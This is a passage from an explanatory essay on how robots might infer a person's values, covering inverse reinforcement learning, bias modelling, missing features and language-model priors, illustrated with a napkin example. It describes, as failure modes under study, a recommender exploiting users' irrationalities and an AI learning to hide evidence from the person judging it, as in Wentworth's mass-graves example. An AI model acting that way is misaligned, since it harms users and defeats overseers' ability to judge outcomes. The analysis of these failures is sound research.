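People make these judgements about each other all day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The theorem therefore does not rule out a robot that infers values well, as long as somebody builds such assumptions in.

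Armstrong also published an informal version of the argument, and a commenter thought that a few obvious assumptions would be enough to determine a person's reward function. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. The reversed reward functions imply that he wanted to stab himself, so this one observation is enough to reject them if we assume that he doesn't set out to do what he least wants. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but that a vast number would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. A designer who excluded them all would in effect have written the right one by hand.

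The napkin example suggests that each of them is partly right. Assume that she usually chooses better than at random, that she wants something, and that her wishes don't reverse within an hour for no reason. These assumptions exclude all three degenerate readings and the mirror image. They don't exclude the following:

- She never noticed the writing.
- She decided at nine not to call, and changed her mind over a glass of wine.
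- Her ring fell into the bin, and she doesn't care about the number.

In the first case the robot should save the next napkin, and in the third it can throw it away. The second is less clear. To tell which case it is in, the robot needs ordinary knowledge, such as how often people overlook writing on a napkin. If it gets this wrong, it loses a phone number, but if it accepted the mirror image, it would work against her in everything it did. A few modest assumptions therefore prevent the worst errors, though many ordinary ones remain.

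In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend a more systematic assumption, resource rationality, which is that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. This can explain throwing away the napkin as a result of clearing up quickly, but not carefully choosing the worst action every time. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the same idea but doubt that it would be enough. It seems extremely difficult to apply in practice, and if it explains biases as good solutions to our ancestors' problems, it assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

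### Learning the biases from data

A designer could also let the robot learn the planner instead of describing it by hand. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people in 14-by-14 grid worlds where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six kinds of simulated people. One was perfectly rational and another was short-sighted. Two overvalued immediate rewards, but only one of them foresaw that it would be tempted. Of the last two, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it and the other was underconfident. Each kind also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann formula.

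A neural network played the part of the planner. In one method it first learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards how the demonstrator plans, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In another it learned planner and rewards together, but started as an imitation of a perfectly rational planner. The researchers then planned as well as possible with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the true reward this earned:

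| Method | Average over all 12 demonstrators | Rational | Noisily rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learn both, starting near rationality | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The network predicted the demonstrators' moves better without the assumption of near-rationality than with it. For the rational demonstrator, it got 72.4% of moves right in new mazes, against 63.6% with the assumption. But the rewards it inferred without the assumption were almost worthless. The reported figure of 2.6% is identical for all 12 demonstrators, which is odd and may be a mistake, but a variant that trained the planner and rewards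 in turn also failed, averaging −3.9%.

So a robot's success in predicting what the woman does is no evidence that it knows what she wants.

The two successful methods each relied on an assumption that could not be learned from the data, either that some of the rewards were known or that people are nearly rational. Shah and colleagues also assumed that the demonstrator has the same biases in every task, which is doubtful for somebody who is careful with money but careless with paper. Learning also had a drawback, because the network planned only approximately. When they replaced it with an exact planner that assumed rationality, the result rose to 98.1% for the rational demonstrator but was 8.7% for the noisily rational one.

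### How much damage small errors do

Those last figures show how badly inference can go when the model of the person is wrong. In the same experiments, though, assuming perfect rationality did little harm when the demonstrator was biased but not noisy, and an agent that did so still earned 83% to 88% of the reward. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because such a demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, and knowing its location was nearly enough to do well in these worlds.

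The theoretical results disagree in a similar way. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is fairly reassuring. If a reward function close to the person's true one would explain her behaviour, the paper's guarantees for the inferred reward still hold, with larger constants. A wrong value for how noisily she chooses only rescales the result. If she is three times as reliable as the robot assumes, it will infer rewards three times too large but rank everything correctly. (In the napkin calculation a wrong β did change the robot's decision, because that robot was choosing between two fixed candidates and could not rescale them.)

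Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward is wrong by more than a given amount, and concluded that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors".

These results are compatible, because a small change in behaviour can correspond to a large change in reward. Turning the Boltzmann formula round gives

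$$Q(\text{keep}) - Q(\text{bin}) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{P(\text{keep})}{P(\text{bin})}$$

Suppose β = 1 and the woman would knowingly throw away an important number once in 10,000 times. The formula gives a difference in value of 9.2. If lapses of attention raise the rate to once in 100, her behaviour changes by less than one percentage point, but the inferred difference halves to 4.6.

A lapse can also reverse the robot's conclusion. Take the values from the shelf example, with β = 3 and even odds that the number matters. If the robot assumes that she has read the napkin, seeing her bin it lowers the probability that the number matters to about 1 in 7,700. Then she searches the bin, which she would do half the time if the number mattered and once in a thousand times otherwise. The probability rises only to 6%, so the robot concludes that she is probably looking for something else. If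 it had allowed a 2% chance that she hadn't noticed the writing, the probability that the number matters would have risen to 91%.

Real people depart from the standard models. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that these models are wrong in most applications. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that earlier work on modelling people's errors assumed that their behaviour stays the same over time. But after losing a number this way, the woman will probably check napkins before binning them, so her behaviour will have changed even though her values haven't.

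A robot with the wrong model of how a person makes decisions may attribute a value to them that they never had. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long things take. But a robot that explained the student's lateness by a preference for immediate rewards might infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete his draft so that he could do it again.

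Irrationality can make values easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole no matter how much the rewards near it are worth, so the robot learns nothing about those rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the robot where that reward is. This works only if the robot knows she is an optimist.

### The danger of learning biases first

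A robot that understands the woman's lapses could save her phone numbers, but it could also exploit the lapses, for instance by asking her, when she is too distracted to think, whether it may throw everything away. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that knowing her irrationalities is more dangerous than knowing her values, because a system that knows only her irrationalities has to exploit them to get its way, whereas one that knows only her values has to offer her something she wants.

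Their model is a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and succeeds if the user watches it to the end. Five features of each video concern what the user enjoys, such as the storyline, and five concern tricks, such as cliffhangers. If Δ<sub>R</sub> is the mismatch with the user's preferences and Δ<sub>p</sub> the mismatch with the tricks that work on the user, the chance of success is

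$$P(\text{watches to the end}) = e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

The user's own reward for watching is 10 − 100Δ<sub>R</sub><sup>2</sup>, compared with 0 for doing something else. It depends only on the preferences.

A system that knew everything about the user succeeded about 77% of the time but left the user worse off, with an average reward of −2.4. One that always chose the video the user would like best succeeded only 46% of the time but gave the user an average reward of about +3. The system that started out knowing only the user's preferences did the least harm at first, while the one that started out knowing only the user's irrationalities began by exploiting them as fully as it could. Both approached −2.4 as they learned the rest.

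The model supports a narrower conclusion than the one Gorman and Armstrong draw. It defines tricks as having no value to the user, so a system that starts with knowledge of tricks is bound to look worse. All the systems that did harm also had the goal of getting videos watched, and knowing the user's preferences only delayed the harm. The delay could still help if designers used it to correct the system's goal. The model's result counts against one of Shah's two successful methods, which learns a person's biases first and uses them to work out the person's values.

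### Whether there is one value function to find

So far we have assumed that the woman has a reward function for the robot to find. Armstrong doubts that people have one. He imagines an agent that presses a left-hand button until somebody else presses a third button, marked X, after which it presses the right-hand one. Pressing X again switches it back. Perhaps the agent likes the left button and X is a kind of coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it always liked the right button and X frees it from an obligation to press the left. Or X may change its tastes. Knowing the agent's entire program doesn't settle which of these interpretations is correct.

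People can be much like this agent. At nine the woman wants a clear table and a quiet life, and at ten she wants to phone somebody. Armstrong thinks she has many partial preferences, such as "I would rather be rich than poor" and "I would rather have a tidy table than a messy one". Each compares two situations in one respect while holding the rest fixed. These preferences can conflict, and they don't cover many situations. A single value function has to be constructed from them.

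Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the assumptions and the AI does most of the inferring. In outline, the steps are:

1. Identify the partial preferences in a person's mental models at one time, including those that a brief hypothetical question would bring to mind, and estimate how strong each one is.
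2. Group similar preferences and extend them to situations she has never considered, giving less weight to her reactions to very strange ones.
3. Use her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, to raise or lower the weights of the others.
4. Add everything up, so that conflicting preferences lead to a compromise.

Suppose she gives a weight of 3 to being able to call somebody, 2 to having a tidy table, and 1.5 to not being a person who hoards scraps. Keeping the napkin scores 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the robot should throw it away. But she also wishes she were less fussy about tidiness. If this meta-preference halves the weight on the tidy table, keeping the napkin scores 3 − 1 − 1.5 = +0.5, and the robot should keep it. If it reduces that weight by only a fifth, the score is −0.1, and the robot should still throw the napkin away. Her wish may be too vague to determine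 how much it should count, so the designer has to decide.

Armstrong accepts this. He wants the result to be adequate rather than elegant, and hopes that most reasonable choices would avoid disasters, partly because the sum also includes strong general preferences, such as not wanting everybody dead. His plan avoids his own theorem by using mental models as evidence in addition to behaviour. But treating the contents of those models as her preferences is itself a normative assumption, and nobody can yet read the models reliably from a brain. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an invented agent much simpler than a person.

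His view matters in practice even if nobody carries out the plan. A robot that assumes she knows her own reward function will treat "clear everything" as final once she has confirmed it, but one that assumes her answer reflects only what is on her mind will consider whether she was thinking of the napkin.

### Norms for a social role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for aligning AI with human values. They object to four assumptions they find throughout alignment research: that people approximately maximise a utility function, that rational agents should do so, that an AI serving one person should satisfy her preferences, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

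They first object that people construct preferences from reasons and values. The woman may want to keep the number because throwing it away would be unkind to the guest who wrote it, and a ranking of outcomes leaves out that reason. Her values may also be incommensurable, meaning she has no set trade-off between kindness and tidiness until something forces her to choose. Preferences also change with time and context, so it is unclear which ones a robot should match.

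They propose that an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. For example, a good household helper asks before throwing away a handwritten note, whoever wrote it and even if no one has worked out what it is worth. Under this norm, the robot can handle the napkin correctly without a value for the phone call or a theory of the woman's biases. The norm also protects the guest, whose preferences might be ignored by a robot designed to serve only the woman.

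But somebody still has to decide what the norm covers. It must cover the phone number but not a shopping list for things she has already bought, and a helper makes that distinction by thinking about what people want from notes. A good helper also learns that this woman keeps ticket stubs and hates being asked about receipts. So the norms of the role include paying attention to her preferences, and the helper still has to infer them, though on a smaller scale. Norms do limit the damage when the inference fails, since a helper who has misjudged her would still not burn her post.

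Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think learning reward functions is suitable for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Clearing a table is usually such a task, but the napkin example shows that it can stop being one without warning.

### Value functions as approximations

A value function can be useful even if it doesn't exist in anybody's head. Economists have long treated utility this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in the modern theory, preferences are basic, and theorists construct the utility function to represent them.

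Inferring a person's reward function is useful in practice because it summarises their behaviour and helps predict it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, repeats Ng and Russell's point that a reward function often describes behaviour far more briefly than a list of what the person does in each situation. It can also apply to situations that nobody has demonstrated. Researchers have inferred reward functions from expert drivers and used them successfully to guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings. The review also cites a proof that, given suitably varied environments, an inferred reward can carry over to new ones even if the data do not fully determine it.

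Success of this kind is weaker evidence about values than it seems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training language models with people's judgements of their answers, notes that developers in practice try to improve particular skills and don't measure how well a model matches specific values. Similarly, good driving shows only that an inferred reward works on roads, where nearly everybody wants to arrive without a crash.

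In the home, the approximation can be rough. The first napkin calculation valued a phone call at 10. If the robot is sure that the phone number matters and that she has no other copy, it should keep the napkin as long as a call is worth more than about 2.2, so it could overestimate the call's value more than fourfold and still choose correctly. But it must get the sign right, and watching her can't determine the sign unless the robot also assumes that she is, on the whole, trying to get what she wants.

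## How large is the information gap between a person and a robot?

Even if the robot can safely assume that the woman is trying to get what she wants, it still has nearly everything about her home to learn. It may lack:

1. Facts that she knows and it doesn't, such as whose number is on the napkin.
2. Features that she cares about and it doesn't represent. If it describes napkins only by size, position and cleanliness, the one with the number is just another used napkin.
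3. Values that she has never put into words, such as whether she would keep the number of somebody she doesn't intend to call.

A person can supply missing facts by answering questions. Their answers won't help with a missing feature unless the robot detects that something is missing, and they may have no answer about a value they have never thought about.

### Counting the missing facts

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the robot has to learn where 300 household objects belong, and each is equally likely to belong in any of 15 places, such as a particular drawer or shelf. The robot then lacks

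$$300 \times \log_2 15 \approx 1{,}172 \text{ bits}$$

A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so she would have to answer about 1,170 questions. At ten seconds each, that would take more than three hours.

No sensible designer would give the robot so little to start with, because most people keep milk in the fridge. Suppose instead that the robot has a prior which puts 0.9 on one place for each object, is right nine times out of ten, and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 14 places. The uncertainty about one object is then

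$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 \;-\; 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{14} \approx 0.85 \text{ bits}$$

For 300 objects that comes to about 255 bits, so the prior has closed more than three quarters of the gap.

To need only about 255 questions, the robot would have to choose them well. If it is already 90% sure that the kettle goes on the worktop, asking about the kettle yields only 0.47 bits on average. Asking whether six such objects all belong in their usual places would be better, since the chance of a yes is then 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53%. Asking about the objects one at a time would take about 416 questions.

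The numbers of objects and places are invented, and the calculation assumes that each object has one right place that never changes. It also assumes that each object's place is independent of the others. In a real kitchen, a robot that learns where one mug goes also learns a lot about where the other mugs go, which makes the gap smaller.

The prior is weakest on the sentimental exceptions. Thirty of the 300 objects belong in places the prior rates as unlikely, and they might include a chipped mug that is kept on a desk because it was her father's. Learning where that mug belongs takes log<sub>2</sub>(14/0.1), or 7.1 bits, compared with 3.9 for a robot with no prior. Bits also don't measure how much a mistake matters, so a napkin in the wrong drawer counts the same as a napkin in the bin.

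### Where people put things

The figure of 0.9 is probably too high if the prior comes only from what people in general do. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room by dragging them onto surfaces such as shelves and tables. Each person arranged both rooms twice, once from scratch and once by improving an existing layout.

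People agreed surprisingly little on where to put objects. The researchers compared each pair of layouts using the Jaccard index, which is the number of placements two people share divided by the number of distinct placements across both layouts. The index averaged 0.27 overall, with averages of 0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room. With ten objects in a room, 0.27 means two people put only about four of them in the same place.

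Disagreement between people limits how good a general prior can be. If a share *p* of people choose the most popular place for an object, two people will both choose it *p*<sup>2</sup> of the time. Two people agree on about 43% of objects, so *p* can't average more than about 0.65. Replacing 0.9 with 0.65 in the calculation above raises the remaining gap from 255 bits to about 680.

However, the participants were arranging somebody else's things in a room they didn't live in. A participant who put the magazine on the coffee table might have been just as happy with it on the side table. A robot doesn't need to learn choices nobody cares about, so it may need to learn fewer than 680 bits.

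Fashae and colleagues wanted to describe these differences with four constructs:

- Spatial practicality: things go where they naturally fit in the room.
- Habitual convenience: things in frequent use are easy to reach.
- Semantic coherence: things for the same task go together.
- Commonsense appropriateness: things go where most people would expect them.

After each task, participants rated their agreement with twelve statements such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine", with three statements for each construct. A factor analysis, which is used to find groups of answers that rise and fall together, supported four factors that broadly matched the constructs. Together, these factors explained 61% of the variation in the answers.

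Participants also rated how satisfied they were with each layout. A rise of one standard deviation in the score for spatial practicality or semantic coherence roughly tripled the odds of higher satisfaction. The same rise in habitual convenience nearly doubled the odds. For commonsense appropriateness, the odds rose by a factor of 1.6, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.102). The researchers suggest that people use common sense to rule out places, such as the counter for food that would spoil there, and use the other constructs to choose among the places that remain. Commonsense appropriateness also overlapped with the other constructs in people's answers, which makes a separate effect harder to detect.

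They then built a planner that scores a whole arrangement *X* by

$$R(X) = w_1 f_1(X) + w_2 f_2(X) + w_3 f_3(X) + w_4 f_4(X)$$

Each *f* measures how well the arrangement satisfies one construct, and the weights *w* come from a participant's questionnaire. GPT-4 supplied the commonsense scores, and the first round of layouts supplied the other estimates. The planner searched for the arrangement with the highest score, and the researchers compared it with the participant's own second layout. They did this for four participants:

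| Participant's strongest construct | Room | Objects in the participant's own place |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic coherence | Kitchen | 9 of 10 |
| Habitual convenience | Kitchen | 8 of 10 |
| Spatial practicality | Living room | 6 of 10 |
| None, all weights equal | Living room | 4 of 10 |

The planner got 27 of 40 objects right, but the study reports no comparison with a simpler planner, so we can't tell how much the four constructs contributed. Some mistakes were odd, such as putting a cushion in a decorative bowl in both living rooms. For the spatial participant, Fashae and colleagues attribute such oddities to low weights on semantics and common sense. But the cushion also went into the bowl for the participant with equal weights, who gave common sense more weight than any of the other three participants did.

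### When the robot's vocabulary is too small

None of the four constructs would lead the robot to keep the napkin with the phone number. The napkin has no natural place in the room, she doesn't use it every day, it resembles the other used napkins, and most people would expect to find it in the bin. The robot will throw it away whatever weights it learns for her. It needs another feature, such as whether somebody has written on the object by hand.

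In the discussion of Armstrong's bucket of water, a commenter observed, and Armstrong agreed, that designers are already partly choosing a robot's preferences when they decide what it keeps track of, because that decision rules some preferences out. If the robot's model of the world doesn't include salt, for example, nobody can tell it to care about salt.

Recording everything the sensors pick up isn't enough to avoid the choice, as the alignment researcher John Wentworth explains in *The Pointers Problem*. The woman values something like "being able to ring the man I talked to", which is part of her own model of the world. She infers it from what she sees, and statisticians call such an inferred quantity a latent variable. She doesn't value a pattern of light on her retina, because she wants the number to be safe even when it is in a closed drawer. She doesn't value particular molecules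 either, since people had values long before they knew any particle physics.

Wentworth points out in *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* that people's preferences are about high-level objects but the world is made of quantum fields, so a robot needs some way to connect the two.

A robot that gets this connection wrong can learn to produce something that merely tends to accompany what she wants. Let *X* stand for the latent variables she cares about, *u*(*X*) for how much she values them, and *o* for what she observes. When she judges a situation, she can use only her estimate,

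$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(X) \mid o\right]$$

but she wants *u*(*X*) itself to be high. Suppose the robot shows her photographs of several ways to clear the table, and she gives low marks to those in which the napkin is visible in the bin. The robot may learn that she dislikes *seeing* handwriting in the bin and bury the napkin under the coffee grounds. Wentworth's own example is an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds. They rank a world low if they notice mass graves in the news, so the AI learns to prefer killings that stay out of the news.

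She may also value something that doesn't exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for somebody who values the happiness of ghosts. Similarly, the guest might have made up the number on the napkin. If the robot uses her model of the world, it will preserve a useless napkin. If it uses its own more accurate model, "being able to ring him" doesn't refer to anything, and her values don't determine what it should do instead. A commenter on the post suggested that the answer should depend on the person, because people often find out that something they valued isn't real and have their own views about what to do then. She might want to know at once, or she might prefer to keep the napkin as a funny story.

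Household objects are an easier case than ghosts. Wentworth accepts that some latent variables, such as trees, correspond to patterns that any good model of the world would contain. A row of digits in ballpoint pen is probably another such pattern. Another commenter argued that machine-learning systems will learn much of the necessary common sense because it helps them predict what people say and do. Wentworth replied that a system can learn something without acting on it. If its objective refers to whatever is typed on a keyboard, it may detect that a cat is walking on the keys and still follow what the cat types.

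### Measuring the mismatch

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, give a formula for how well a robot's features match a person's. A representation φ turns what somebody observes into the features they use for a task. With φ<sub>R</sub> for the robot's representation and φ<sub>H</sub> for the person's, their alignment is

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \left\| F^{\top}\phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \right\|^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

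Here *o<sub>R</sub>* and *o<sub>H</sub>* are what the robot and the person observe in the same situation *s*. The formula takes the linear map *F* that best reconstructs the person's features from the robot's and adds up the remaining squared errors. The last term subtracts λ for every feature the robot uses, because irrelevant features can lead the robot to learn accidental patterns.

Suppose the robot represents the five napkins with one feature, "used napkin", which is 1 for all of them. The woman's feature is "has a number on it", which is 1 for one napkin and 0 for the other four. The robot's best reconstruction of her feature is 0.2 for every napkin, and the squared errors add up to 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 4 × 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 0.8. A second feature for handwriting would reduce the error to zero but add a penalty of λ, so it improves alignment if λ is less than 0.8.

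In practice nobody can look up φ<sub>H</sub>, so the formula is more useful as a statement of the goal than as a measurement. After reviewing more than 100 papers, Bobu and colleagues concluded that it is unreasonable to expect a robot's representation to match a person's by default. Better-structured representations gave better alignment, but always required more human effort.

### Detecting and teaching a missing feature

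A robot can sometimes notice that it lacks a feature because a person's behaviour stops making sense. Without a feature for handwriting, it sees the woman bin four napkins and keep a fifth that looks the same. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a test for missing features that uses β, the parameter for how reliably a person picks the better action. The robot estimates β when a person corrects it. If no weighting of its existing features makes the correction look sensible, the estimate falls, and below a set threshold the robot concludes that its features are inadequate.

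But a low β can also mean that the person was careless. Suppose she puts the wrong thing in the bin, or leaves rubbish out of it, about one time in 21, the rate β = 3 gave in the earlier napkin calculation. She would then accidentally leave out at least one of five blank napkins on about 22% of evenings, so one kept napkin is weak evidence of a missing feature. If she kept four out of 20 over several evenings, carelessness would be a poor explanation, because the chance of at least four accidents is about 1.3%. But by then the robot might have thrown away a phone number. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) describes reliable detection as still difficult in many real situations. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also distinguishes a missing feature from one that the robot has learned badly.

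Once the robot has detected a gap, it asks the person for feature traces. In the main example, a robot arm carries coffee over a laptop, and its owner wants to teach it to keep its distance. She places the arm above the laptop, where the feature is at its strongest, and moves it away until she is comfortable. The robot assumes that the feature decreases along the way. Allowing for mistakes, it takes the probability that state *s* has more of the feature than state *s′* to be

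$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

Every pair of points on a trace gives one such comparison. A trace with 39 points, the average in the experiments on a real arm, provides 741 comparisons, which helps explain why a few traces are enough. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the robot then uses the original correction to work out how much weight to give the feature.

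The researchers tested this in three tasks where the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The robot learned rewards closer to the true ones than a method that learned from whole demonstrations did, however much data each method received. In a user study, 12 people gave ten traces for each of three features in a simulator. The features they taught were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than those taught by experts (p = 0.096), though a study of this size could miss a real difference. All 12 had a technical background, and the researchers had told them which feature to teach.

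Feature traces aren't always the best use of a person's time. In tests with a simulated person and a real robot, the method in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) did better than feature traces when features were missing.

A trace can also teach only what the robot's input contains. In the arm experiments, the input consisted of positions and rotations, so nobody could have taught the arm about handwriting. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) demonstrated the same limit with a robot that should avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. The feature-trace method had no input for whether a cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both cups.

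Ngui and colleagues propose that people also correct the scene. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves or swaps objects until the motion becomes acceptable, so only the changed object can explain the correction. They tried this with a cup beside the laptop. When the person moved the robot away, none of the methods learned that the laptop was what mattered, because the arm was also moving away from the cup. When the person moved the laptop instead, one of the new methods learned roughly the right feature. The woman could similarly swap the napkin for a blank one to show that binning it was now fine. But Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves. They also specified attributes such as "open", "fragile" and "hot" by hand, so somebody would still have to add handwriting to the list.

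### Too little evidence about a known feature

A robot may represent the right feature and still not learn what it is worth. Somebody who shows a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy to attend to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the problem by giving each feature its own β:

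$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Here τ is a movement, φ<sub>i</sub>(τ) is the amount of feature *i* in it, and θ<sub>i</sub> is how much the person values that feature. If she isn't attending to the laptop, β<sub>i</sub> is close to zero and every value of θ<sub>i</sub> fits her demonstrations equally well. The robot therefore looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names them, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

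Merker and colleagues tested the naming part with 12 people and a real robot arm. They scored the quality of what the robot learned on a scale from 0 (the worst test movement) to 1 (the best). Quality rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature it was unsure about. It fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it would do.

The gain came largely from how the robot used the new demonstrations. It gave extra weight to the named feature, on the assumption that people had attended to it. Without that weighting, the result was −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. The robot always named the correct feature in this study, which it might not always do in a home.

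### Values that nobody has put into words

Both teaching methods assume that the person knows what she wants to teach. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues point out that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract for people to know how to demonstrate. A person may be able to say that the robot's tidying makes the flat feel like a hotel, but she has no obvious place to start a trace from "homely" to "hotel".

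She may also not have worked out what she wants. Wentworth recalls reversing a political position in about half an hour after hearing an argument that was new to him. Similarly, the woman may want to keep the number until she remembers that her sister used to date the man who wrote it. Her wishes for the napkin would then change, although she would have learned no new fact about it.

Some values concern who makes a choice. Wentworth notes that people are often unhappy when somebody forces a choice on them, even if they would have chosen the same thing. So a robot may annoy a person by throwing out the napkin, even if it correctly predicted that she would have thrown it out herself.

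A person's past behaviour can't reveal how she values things that her choices have never affected. She has never had to decide what to do with whatever lies behind her wardrobe, because she can't move it. A robot strong enough to move it may find a letter there.

The count in bits doesn't cover such cases, because it depends on her already having an answer to give the robot. If she has never considered the question, asking it may lead her to form a preference, and a slightly different question might have led to a different one. The robot also can't ask her about everything, so it needs a reasonable first guess about a letter behind a wardrobe, which has to come from what other people have said and done about letters.

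## How much everyday common sense do language models supply?

A robot could get its first guess about the letter from a language model, because engineers train these models on an enormous amount of human writing, some of it about old letters. Researchers used to disagree about whether training on data could ever give a machine this kind of judgement.

Armstrong doubted that language models supply much of this common sense. He argued that a machine needs a theory of mind to infer what a person wants from what she does. People have one by instinct and can't easily spell it out. He concluded that, by Moravec's paradox, it will be very hard to give to a machine, and that somebody will have to build it in deliberately.

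A commenter thought this was the weakest step in Armstrong's plan, because the same reasoning would apply to recognising pictures of cats, which people also do by instinct. Yet the best cat-recognising programs use general methods that work for many other things, and a program designed specially for cats would tend to do worse. Armstrong replied that he was willing to believe the same methods might work for theory of mind if they were trained on the right data, but added that this would not help where people's preferences are undefined.

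Wentworth's commenter expected machines to learn common sense because it helps with prediction. In the commenter's example, somebody says that a restaurant gave them a million packets of hot sauce, and a system will better predict how many are in the bag if it has learned that people exaggerate. The commenter added that engineers will build machines with common sense because most useful tasks require it. People seem to learn it too, since toddlers are often too literal and grow out of it. We would still need to make sure that the system uses its common sense when it interprets instructions and that it isn't trying to deceive us. Wentworth doubted that the common sense every capable machine needs would include the parts that human values depend on.

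Language models show that the commenters were partly right. The models can usually identify what another person knows, even though nobody programmed a theory of mind into them, but they use that information less reliably.

### From text to a first guess

A language model estimates how likely each word is to come next in a text. A designer can use these estimates to compare places where an object might belong. If *c* is a description of the scene and the name of a place consists of the words *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w<sub>n</sub>*, its score is

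$$\log P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Suppose a language model is given the text "There is a used paper napkin on the dinner table. It belongs in the". The model might give "bin" a probability of 0.4. For "kitchen drawer", it might give "kitchen" 0.05 and then "drawer" 0.1, which multiply to 0.005, so "bin" is 80 times as likely. But "kitchen bin" might score only 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, even though it means the same bin, because every extra word lowers the score. Designers can avoid this by giving the model a list of lettered options and comparing the probabilities of the letters.

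The same method works for deciding whether to tidy something at all. If the robot asks the model whether the woman would want to keep a napkin, the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.03, or 0.85 if the description mentions a handwritten phone number. The robot should keep the napkin if the probability that the number matters is above about 0.22, according to the first napkin calculation. If it uses the model's answer as that probability, it throws away the blank napkins and keeps the fifth, which has the phone number on it.

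These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what a language model adds. A language model can take handwriting into account as soon as the description mentions it, without being taught a feature for it. The model also saves the woman from answering hundreds of questions about where ordinary things go.

The probabilities describe what people write, though, and only indirectly what they do at home. Hardly anybody writes about throwing away a blank napkin, and a phone number on a napkin probably appears in stories mostly when it matters to the plot. A language model may therefore overestimate how often such numbers matter. Keeping one napkin unnecessarily does little harm, but a robot with the same bias about every scrap of paper would keep too many to clear the table.

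### When the picture leaves out the decisive detail

The language model can use a detail such as the handwriting only if it is included in the model's input. In *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, Kwon, Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot tidying a desk on which somebody has built an elaborate Lego sports car. A person would leave the car alone, and a language model can reach the same conclusion if it is told that the car is an advanced Lego model and not a toy that a toddler put together. But a vision-language model may describe it only as a car. If a bag hides half of the car, the image may not show which kind it is, and the robot has to look from somewhere else.

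Their system does this in five steps:

1. A vision-language model lists the objects on the surface. (In the experiments, the researchers supplied a correct list.)
2. GPT-4, working only with text, thinks about how to tidy each object and asks a yes-or-no question that would help it decide, such as whether the car is made of Lego.
3. GPT-4 picks one of five camera angles, and the robot takes a close-up. For an opaque mug, it would choose the view from above.
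4. A vision-language model, InstructBLIP, answers the question from the close-up.
5. GPT-4 chooses one of five ways to tidy the object.

The system can repeat the second, third and fourth steps, and in the tests it ran through them five times.

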